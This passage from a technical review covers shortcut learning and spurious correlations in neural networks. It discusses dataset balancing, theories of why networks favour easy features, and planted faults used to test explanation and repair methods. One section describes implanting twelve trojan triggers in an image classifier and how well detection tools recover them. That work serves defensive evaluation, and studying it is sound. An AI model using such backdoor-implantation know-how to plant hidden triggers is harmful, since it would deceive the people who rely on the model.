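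Serrano and colleagues then checked whether models trained on the reweighted data were more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another. For RoBERTa, the evidence of a difference was weaker than before but still strong on SNLI and QQP, and there was no clear evidence of one on QNLI. Small networks without pretraining still showed the difference on all three datasets, so RoBERTa's pretraining can't be the only cause.

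These tests measure how certain the difference is, not how large, so they don't show how much reweighting helped. The examples with unusual labels may also just be harder. Serrano and colleagues suggest that some are of lower quality, and that 13 examples with a large weight still offer less variety than 2,368 with a small one. They conclude that reweighting existing data may not be enough. The experiment supports this but doesn't show whether collecting many new examples with "nobody" would work.

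#### Editing examples

Editing creates new examples from old ones, and Gardner and colleagues worked out when it produces balanced data. Suppose a word appears with the positive label in a share p of examples, and the editors leave the word in place but change enough of the text to reverse the label with probability s. If s doesn't depend on the original label, the share in the edited examples is

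p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

This equals 1/2 if s is 1/2, whatever p was. In a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, edits changed the answer about 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost all words in the edited set passed the test for balance. In a set of film reviews, the editors reversed every opinion, and the edited reviews were about as unbalanced as the originals.

If 60% of the examples containing a word have a given label, reversing every label changes that share to 40%, which is just as far from 50%. Using the edited examples together with the originals brings the share to 50%. This is why Niven and Kao could balance their arguments by adding a negated copy of each. The method only works for words the editors leave in place, and the editors' own wording can add new cues. Feder and colleagues warn that people asked to rewrite a contradiction without negation may find another easy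 way to contradict the premise.

#### Filtering and background knowledge

Dataset builders can also train a model to find examples that are easy to answer from cues, then discard them. HellaSwag was filtered this way, and the first models tested on it scored 47%. Later models reached 93%, which Schwartz and Stanovsky see as part of an arms race in which stronger models find subtler cues that the filter missed. Better understanding could also raise scores, but Llama 2 does well when given only the answer options, which shows that the filter left cues behind.

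Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data in which gifts bring joy and disappointment equally often couldn't learn this default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not rely on.

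One proposed alternative is to give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and to let them decline to answer when the text is unclear. A version of RoBERTa trained on film reviews had to label a sentence saying that, to the writer's great surprise, a film had turned out different from what the writer expected. It chose "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant.

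The loss of useful defaults is an argument against balancing training data. The argument is weaker for test sets, since models don't learn from them.

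## Why trained models use some correlated features and ignore others

Nearly every feature correlates with the label, but a correlation does harm only if a model relies on it. Whether a model does so depends on more than the data. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, for example, BERT and RoBERTa relied on different sets of cues after training on the same sentences.

Sometimes a model relies on a spurious feature because the feature improves its predictions, as in the invented bird collection. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for linear regression, which implies that relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on test data from the same source. Networks also rely on spurious features when the core feature is the better predictor, which is harder to explain.

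### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A lake that fills most of a photograph is probably more available than a pair of webbed feet. Availability is closely related to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to fit simple features before, or instead of, complex ones.

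To vary the two properties independently, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial examples as follows:

1. Choose a label, +1 or −1.
2. Draw one number for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Each number usually has the same sign as the label, and how often it does is the feature's predictivity.
3. Multiply each number by a scale factor, which sets the feature's availability, and spread the result over 100 inputs in a random pattern of its own.
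4. Add the two patterns together and give the network only the sum.

A larger scale factor makes a feature's pattern stand out more without changing how well the feature predicts the label. Even an ideal classifier would use both features to some extent, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but had a larger scale factor, networks relied on it too much. They still did when its predictivity was only 0.85 and its scale factor was 64 times that of the core feature. The bias toward the shortcut was stronger in deeper networks and when the core feature was encoded in a more complicated way.

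The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was four times the size of the square, ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the circle's colour, even if it was less predictive than the square's.

Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines pictures of birds with chosen backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. These changes made the background less available without changing how well it predicted the label, so predictivity can't explain the recovery.

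### Features in the network's kernel

Networks use some correlated features and ignore others partly because of how they learn. A very wide network behaves approximately like a fixed *kernel*, a function that determines how much training on one input changes the network's output for another. This *neural tangent kernel* has a set of output patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

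Hermann and colleagues compared the kernels of two networks with one hidden layer. The first was linear, and the second used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Under their assumptions, the linear network's kernel has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature can make that pattern stronger or weaker, but it can't change the pattern's share of the output, so the theorem finds no bias. The ReLU network has two such patterns, and rescaling a feature changes the mix. The output is then more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

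a × μ

where a is the feature's scale factor and μ is its average distance from zero in each class. In this setup, a predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and a predictivity of 0.85 to μ ≈ 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore has the greater influence once its scale factor is about 1.24 times as large.

The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, which reveals little about the size of the effect in practice. The result also assumes a very wide network, almost no variation within each class and an approximate form of the ReLU kernel. Its definition of bias is narrow, covering only whether rescaling changes the pattern mix. The linear network already favours available features, because its single pattern gives each feature a weight of a²μ.

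Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption about variation and found a bias in linear networks too. They modelled the data as clusters, with large clusters for examples that follow the spurious correlation and small ones for the exceptions. The directions that point towards large clusters tend to have the largest eigenvalues. The error along each direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time, so the network learns directions with larger eigenvalues faster. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the network will have removed 99% of the error along the first direction when it has removed 37% along the second.

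The large clusters still have more influence after training ends. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions and the network minimises squared error, the weight on a cluster's direction is

w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its distance from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 47.5% of the data and another 2.5%, both with m = 1. With no variance, both weights are 1. With v = 0.5, they are about 0.49 and 0.05, so the large cluster has ten times the influence. The assumption that examples in a class hardly vary therefore hides this effect.

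### How rare exceptions tilt a classifier

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) studies tasks that should be easy. The core feature always determines the label, a linear rule is enough to use it, and the spurious feature sometimes disagrees with the label. If a model fails on such a task, the cause can't be that the core feature is unreliable or complicated.

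Suppose a linear classifier is trained to tell cows from camels, with most cows on grass and most camels on sand. With enough training, it approaches the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct answer. If every animal's shape were equally clear, this solution would ignore the background completely, however strong the correlation between background and animal.

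But real examples vary in difficulty, and a large group usually contains harder ones than a small group does. Suppose the least clear animal on its usual background has a shape score of 0.1, while the least clear one on an unusual background has 0.5. The background contributes +1 when it is the usual one and −1 when it isn't. With a weight w on shape and s on background, the classifier needs

0.1w + s ≥ 1 (usual background)

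0.5w − s ≥ 1 (unusual background)

A classifier that ignores the background needs a shape weight of w = 10, while one that uses it needs only w = 3.33 and a background weight of s = 0.67. This reduces the size of the weights, √(w² + s²), from 10 to 3.4, so the max-margin classifier, which favors smaller weights, uses the background. It then misclassifies an animal with a shape score of 0.1 on an unusual background, because the total score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, although shape alone would have given the right answer.

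Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. They confirmed on images of handwritten digits that a classifier needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain harder examples, but they leave the explanation open. As the spurious correlation gets stronger, the group of exceptions shrinks, and the classifier puts more weight on the spurious feature.

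However, large margins can't be the only cause of shortcuts. Lim and colleagues analysed a training method that penalises large outputs, and therefore large margins. A linear network trained this way could still rely heavily on a shortcut.

The second imbalance, a *statistical skew*, arises because training stops after a finite number of steps. In the version where every animal's shape is equally clear, suppose 95% of the animals are on their usual background. If shape and background both take the values +1 and −1, the first training step moves the weight on shape by 1 unit and the weight on background by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 units. Later steps reduce the background's relative weight, but they keep shrinking because the network already classifies the examples correctly. The ratio of the background's weight to the shape's can fall as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps.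 At that rate, the ratio reached after 1,000 steps takes until step 1,000,000 to halve.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder examples, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained without the duplicates, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

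### Learning the shortcut first

The factor of 0.9 in that first training step also appears in a condition derived by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. In their simplified model, a network learns the spurious feature first if

βₛ × (2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples that follow the correlation. If α is 95%, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. If α is 60%, it has to be five times as strong. Fazla and Hashemi also trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

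*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows how the first feature a network learns can prevent it from later switching to a better one. In the paper's task, the label depends on whether two inputs have different signs (the "exclusive or", or XOR), so neither input alone predicts it. A third input matches the label most of the time, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.

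Early in training, the weight on the third input grows exponentially because that input is directly linked to the label. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but their initial updates are much smaller. Once the third input dominates, the network classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. These examples then change the weights very little, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut can still dominate after the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned XOR without the third input. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the correlation and 0% on those that reverse it. Every batch contains new examples, so the network isn't memorising exceptions.

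The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the researchers kept the share fixed and large enough in simulations, the network eventually learned XOR, but some hidden units continued to respond to the third input, the shortcut, while others responded to XOR. The proof for this case covers only an idealised network with a single unit.

### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

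A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, including the exceptions to a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this can make the network rely more on the shortcut. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task was to recognise blond hair and most blond people were women. During training, they weighted examples from rarer groups, such as blond men, more heavily so that every group counted equally.

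| | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models made no errors on the training data and had a lower average error on test data, but their test errors were concentrated in the smallest groups.

In the invented collection of 1,000 bird photographs, the background rule gets wrong the 50 birds on an unusual background, and the body rule gets 80 birds wrong. If all four combinations of bird and background count equally, the background rule has an error of 50%, because it fails completely on two of the four, while the body rule has an error of 8%. A small model that can't memorise individual photographs therefore does better with the body rule. A large model can reach zero error with either rule by memorising the photographs that the rule gets wrong, which number 80 for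 the body rule and 50 for the background rule. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require less memorisation, and so keep the background rule.

Simulations supported this. The researchers generated 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which followed the correlation, and made the core feature much noisier than the spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while that of large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best.

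This explanation also suggests discarding examples from the majority groups, because a shortcut that fails as often as it works doesn't reduce how much the model has to memorise. A large model trained on the remaining examples, less than 5% of the data, performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

These results don't show that larger models are generally more prone to shortcuts, because larger models did worse only when the researchers gave the rare groups extra weight. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high for models of every size. In ImageNet experiments by Xiao and colleagues, misleading backgrounds hurt the more accurate networks less.

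### The cost of a rule and its errors

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation counts the exceptions to each rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also count the cost of the rule itself. They treat learning as a way of describing all the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = bits for the rule + N × bits per example

where N is the number of examples. The cost per example covers whatever the rule leaves uncertain, so it is low for a rule that is usually right. A learner that compresses the data as well as possible uses the rule with the lowest total.

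Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.3 bits per example to encode the labels, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy. The core rule takes 10,000 bits to describe but only 0.05 bits per example to encode the labels (about 99.4% accuracy). The core rule saves 0.25 bits per example, so it makes up for its additional 9,900 bits after 9,900 / 0.25 = 39,600 examples.

| Examples | Shortcut | Core rule |
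|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 bits | 10,050 bits |
| 39,600 | 11,980 bits | 11,980 bits |
| 100,000 | 30,100 bits | 15,000 bits |

More data from the same source can therefore help, even though it leaves the correlation in place. The amount needed depends on how often the shortcut fails. If the shortcut required 0.06 bits per example, the core rule would need 990,000 examples to overtake it. No amount of data will help if the core rule is the less accurate one, as in the invented bird collection, where the background rule requires about 0.29 bits per photograph and the body rule 0.40.

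More data can also do harm. Suppose a third rule identifies which hospital an X-ray came from and adjusts its diagnosis to that hospital. It takes 50,000 bits, plus only 0.01 bits per example. Its total becomes shorter than the core rule's after 40,000 / 0.04 = 1,000,000 examples, and it may fail at a new hospital. Under the compression account, the learner uses the simple shortcut below 39,600 examples, the core rule between 39,600 and a million, and the hospital-specific rule above a million.

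Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, in which a network had to tell small digits from large ones. The simple shortcut was colour, and the complicated one was a set of small watermarks that the network had to learn one by one. The researchers predicted the number of examples at which the network would switch from one feature to another, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

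The researchers scored each rule by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measuring how much extra error built up before the network learned the rule. A network needs many examples to learn a rule with a high score, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by low availability. The high correlation shows that how quickly networks learn each feature on its own predicts which feature they will use when several are present. It is weaker evidence that networks behave like compression programs.

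### How the optimiser changes the order

An *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with Muon, a newer one that DeepSeek used to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. In simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Muon rescales each adjustment so that all directions change at about the same rate, which speeds up training and removes this form of simplicity bias.

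The researchers tested the effect on handwritten digits. Each training image contained a single lit pixel whose position revealed the digit, so the pixel and the digit's shape each predicted the label perfectly. Throughout training, the researchers tested each network on images without the pixel and recorded its highest accuracy. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon because it learned the digit's shape first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better because it learned both at once.

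Simplicity bias can therefore protect against a shortcut or promote it, depending on whether the core feature or the spurious one is stronger. Earlier work claimed that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Muon when there are spurious features, but the faint-pixel result is a clear counterexample. SGD's advantage would be harder to obtain in practice, because the comparison used each network's best point in training, and an engineer who doesn't know about the pixel has no pixel-free images to find that point with.

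### Large pretrained models

These accounts mostly agree that a network is most likely to rely on a spurious feature when the feature is easy to extract and exceptions are rare. They also agree that a network may fail to learn a core feature even when it is perfectly predictive, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's network did. They differ on the mechanism, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude from their two skews that no single mechanism explains every failure. If so, a remedy for one failure may not fix another. For example, penalising large margins would not remove the bias that Lim and colleagues found.

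Most of the proofs concern linear networks or networks with one hidden layer, and most of the experiments use small images with one obvious shortcut. Some evidence comes from pretrained networks. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the background's availability also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet. In a pretrained ResNet-18, Lim and colleagues found that shortcut labels matched the leading directions of the kernel better than the true labels did, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, which makes the match less surprising. ResNet-18 is also much smaller than current language models.

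The theory probably applies best when developers adapt a large model to a small dataset. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT is a plausible example. It learned little besides length, which predicted the raters' choices only weakly but is much easier to extract from a text than quality.

Pretraining should reduce the number of examples a model needs before it favors a complex rule over a shortcut. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned much of the structure that a complex rule needs, so the rule takes fewer additional bits to encode. If pretraining cut the core rule in the example from 10,000 bits to 1,000, the rule would overtake the shortcut after 3,600 examples instead of 39,600. This would help explain why the watermark on cardboard cartons affected CLIP less than ResNet-50.

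Pretraining can also reduce the number of bits needed to learn the complicated shortcut. The pathology models that de Jong and colleagues tested had already learned to recognise medical centres, so a classifier built on them would need few extra bits to use that information. If the hospital rule took 2,000 bits instead of 50,000, and the core rule took 1,000, the classifier would switch to the hospital rule after 25,000 examples instead of a million. Marty and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so they did not measure how far pretraining moves either threshold.

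## Injecting a known fault to test detection and repair methods

Many experiments on why networks use shortcuts used spurious features that the researchers had added themselves. Dragutinović and colleagues could tell whether a network was using the lit pixel because they had put it there and could remove it. Researchers take the same approach to test methods meant to find spurious features or stop models from relying on them. They put a known flaw, called an *injected fault*, into the data or model so that they know the right answer in advance.

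Natural data doesn't come with a complete list of spurious features, so people can check each reported feature by hand but can't count the ones a method missed. The first audit of ImageNet missed the hummingbird feeder, which we know only because a second audit found it, and nobody knows what both missed. When researchers plant a feature, they can tell whether a method finds it. They can also run the method on a clean model to see whether it reports the feature anyway. But a model with a planted fault may have learned natural shortcuts too, so a method that reports something else isn't necessarily wrong.

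### Ways to plant a fault

The mildest approach changes neither the data nor the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. In one test, they randomly labelled 25% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, and a simulated user had to recognise such predictions from the explanations. This test establishes exactly which predictions count as untrustworthy, but randomly chosen features may not resemble anything a person would call a shortcut.

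Ribeiro and colleagues also made a faulty classifier by selecting its training examples. They chose pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, so the classifier learned to tell the animals apart by the snow. They did this on purpose, although the famous example is easy to mistake for an accident. Selecting examples keeps every picture and label genuine, but the pictures with snow may also be brighter, for example, so snow may not be the only spurious feature.

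Pasting objects onto chosen backgrounds gives researchers more control. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark made this way with 4,795 training pictures. The released code lets other researchers change the backgrounds and group sizes.

Waterbirds has one planted cue, while UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues built, has two. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, with another object beside it. City cars such as sedans usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants. Country cars such as trucks usually appear on places like forest roads, next to animals like cows. Each cue matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other, so the training pictures divide as follows:

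- both cues match: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%
- only the background matches: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%
- only the object matches: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%
- neither matches: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Researchers can also add a mark to existing pictures, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of one class. They then know exactly which pixels make up the spurious feature, which helps them score heat maps. Or they can change only the labels, for example by relabeling pictures that contain a fork as "cicada". This keeps the pictures natural but makes their labels false.

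### Checking that the model uses the planted feature

A model may not learn a correlation in its training data, so researchers also have to check that it learned the one they injected. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images of birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of pictures of the backgrounds alone as the animal paired with that background in training. This shows that the network had learned the association, but not how it would classify a bird in front of bamboo.

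Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a stricter check. They planted one of three features in a single class: a tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. In hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They then measured

spurious score = P(model predicts the class with the feature added | it did not predict that class before)

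A model was labeled faulty if this score was above 0.85, and clean if its scores for all three features and every class were below 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds makes the labels reliable, but it excludes models that rely moderately on a feature. Some natural shortcuts are that weak. The carton watermark, for example, had only a small average effect on ResNet-50's predictions, so that network might have been labeled clean.

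### Heat maps and false alarms

Both studies tested *feature attribution* methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and usually display the scores as a heat map. In the 2020 study, the heat maps tended to highlight the planted backgrounds, but their measured accuracy depended on what the researchers counted as a correct heat map. Two of the 15 methods scored below 0.08 against a map that highlighted the whole background evenly, but 0.89 and 0.98 against one based on the method's own output for the background without an animal. Planting a fault establishes what the model relies on, but researchers still have to decide what a good explanation of it would look like.

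For the 2022 tests, Adebayo and colleagues used hand and knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. The table shows how closely heat maps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Hands: faulty model | Hands: clean model | Knees: faulty model | Knees: clean model | Dogs: faulty model | Dogs: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
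| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps usually resembled the ideal map for both the faulty model and the clean one. On the dog pictures, the two models' scores were nearly the same, and the simplest method scored higher for the clean model. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether the model used it. This is a reason to be careful with heat maps of natural shortcuts, such as the hospital markers in chest X-rays, unless someone has also altered the feature and seen the prediction change.

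An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged pictures to look at. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's heat maps for such pictures with the clean model's. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They conclude that the heat maps would not reveal the problem. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. Interpreting that difference would require knowing how much the maps of two clean models differ.

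The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it had trouble with the blur. When they tested only for other concepts, the faulty and clean models looked alike. *Influence functions* rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction. They placed more pictures with the planted feature at the top, but only if the user knew to test a picture that had it.

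### What people concluded from the explanations

Even when a method highlights the feature a model relies on, people may not act on it. In the 2020 study, 54 people rated whether a company should sell a model that classified dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the second model's heat maps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

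Only some of the 200 participants in the 2022 study were told about possible spurious features. The median ratings for the faulty model were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who weren't warned, and that only concept activation worked for people who were. That is fair if "working" means that people reject the model. But every kind of explanation did make people more doubtful, lowering the median rating by a point. This drop means little for the influential pictures, because they also lowered unwarned participants' rating of the clean model by a point.

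### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They also object to the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they tried these measures on made-up heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known feature, compared with 1 for a perfect explanation.

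Their alternative is to replace the person with a trained classifier. For each of three planted features (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture), they proceeded as follows:

1. Train 100 models that rely on the feature and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, using new pictures.

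On 3dshapes, a collection of simple computer-generated scenes, the classifier was right for 98.7% to 100% of heat maps, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well when the picture lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class that had never been linked to it, although a person could see nothing unusual in those heat maps. On dSprites, a collection of flat shapes, it was right for 72% to 83% of heat maps overall and 59% to 69% of those for pictures without the feature from unlinked classes.

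This result is compatible with the 2022 study, though the two seem to conflict. The classifier had trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly the same fault, an advantage that Adebayo and colleagues' participants lacked. An engineer who could supply those models would already know what the fault was, so calling the feature "unknown" is questionable. Heat maps can contain traces of a shortcut that people don't notice, and neither study showed how to recognise those traces without examples of the fault. The pictures were also far simpler than X-rays.

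### Twelve trojans in one network

In the examples so far, the planted feature was present in the training pictures, and researchers could choose whether to show it to the user. A flaw may also involve something that no available picture contains. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested methods for this case using *trojans*, also called *backdoors*, which are implanted associations between a specific input pattern, the *trigger*, and a chosen output. Casper and colleagues put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with a small number of altered examples.

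| Type of trigger | Triggers | What the researchers altered | Success rate on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Pasted the patch and changed the label | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Gave the picture that texture and changed the label | 82.0–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Changed only the label | 30.8–42.8% |

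Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any picture, and the other half worked on only one class. The green star, for example, worked only on wallets, making the network label them as orangutans. For every altered wallet, the researchers also put the star on a picture of something else and kept its correct label, so the network had to learn the combination of star and wallet. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

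Casper and colleagues think the natural objects may be the most realistic triggers. They compare a network that answers "cicada" when it sees a fork with the way that any network trained on ImageNet associates forks with food. Both associations come from pictures in which a fork accompanied the label. But a picture with a food label normally shows the food as well, so the network has a core feature to learn from, while the relabeled pictures contained no cicada. (Some researchers go further than this comparison and argue that triggers and natural features can't be told apart at all without extra assumptions.)

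#### Attribution methods against an edge detector

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, with pictures that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each heat map matched the patch's location. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which finds sharp boundaries in a picture without using the network.

Only *occlusion*, which covers part of the picture and measures how much the network's output changes, consistently beat the edge detector on the two networks tested. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did no better. If an edge detector can match a heat map, the heat map may be highlighting the patch because it stands out visually. This might also explain why heat maps of clean models highlighted the hospital tag. The measure is strict, since a method gets little credit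 for highlighting only the part of the patch that the network responds to, but that shouldn't favour an edge detector.

#### Reconstructing a trigger without seeing it

*Feature synthesis* methods generate an image, or a patch to paste onto one, that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. They don't need pictures of the trigger. If forks push the network towards "cicada", the generated image may look like a fork.

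Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods of this kind and two of their own. They showed each method's images to a separate group of 100 people online, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right only 49% of the time. Showing people the images from all nine methods at once seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No method was generally successful at helping people find the style triggers.

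Choosing among eight options is much easier than finding a fault with no list to choose from. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, which could make them easier to find than natural flaws. For both reasons, 49% probably overstates the success rate in ordinary use. The researchers still hesitate to dismiss a tool because it failed here, since 12 triggers can't represent every kind of flaw.

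Casper and colleagues also used one of their methods, SNAFUE, to look for flaws that nobody had planted. It searches natural pictures for ones that change a network's classification when pasted onto another picture. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope made a network classify it as a carton, and adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle made it classify the bicycle as a tricycle. They attribute both mistakes to biases in the dataset. That is plausible, since cats sit in boxes and children ride tricycles, but the true cause of these flaws isn't known, so the explanation can't be checked against it.

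#### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four secret natural-object triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), with success rates of 17.6% to 40%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) challenged competitors to name them without a list of options. Of the five entries, two found all four triggers, two found three and one found only the spoon. One of the two that found all four also beat the earlier record of 49% on the multiple-choice test, but the style triggers remained unsolved.

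This is better evidence than the multiple-choice test, because the competitors had to come up with the answers themselves. But both methods that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. The first, TextCAVs, ranks written descriptions of concepts by how much more the faulty network responds to them than an ordinary ImageNet network does. The second trains an image generator to produce triggers, and also uses differences between the two networks' predictions.

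Comparing a network with a clean one works for a planted fault because the clean network never learned the fault. Comparison would be much less useful for the watermark on cardboard cartons, because any network trained on the same ImageNet pictures could learn the same shortcut. An engineer would need a comparison network trained on data without the bias, which is hard to obtain when nobody has identified the bias.

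### Testing repairs with worst-group accuracy

A planted fault can also test a repair, because researchers know which examples the shortcut gets wrong. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports the following accuracies on Waterbirds after ordinary training:

- 98.1% with the groups in the same proportions as in training
- 88.1% with all four combinations of bird and background counting equally
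- 70.7% in the worst group

A successful repair should raise accuracy on the minority group. But accuracy before the repair varies between studies, even though they all use the same images, so the same repair could look more impressive in one study than in another. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached only 60% accuracy on that group.

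The labels used to score a repair method can also be wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labeled as waterbirds are landbirds, so a network that classifies them correctly by their bodies is scored as wrong. The paper also tests repair methods when the mix of examples within the smallest group changes between training and testing. One existing method, PDE, had slightly outscored the paper's own method on an original dataset, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after such a change. A high worst-group accuracy may therefore apply only to the particular examples in that group.

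#### Repairing one of two shortcuts

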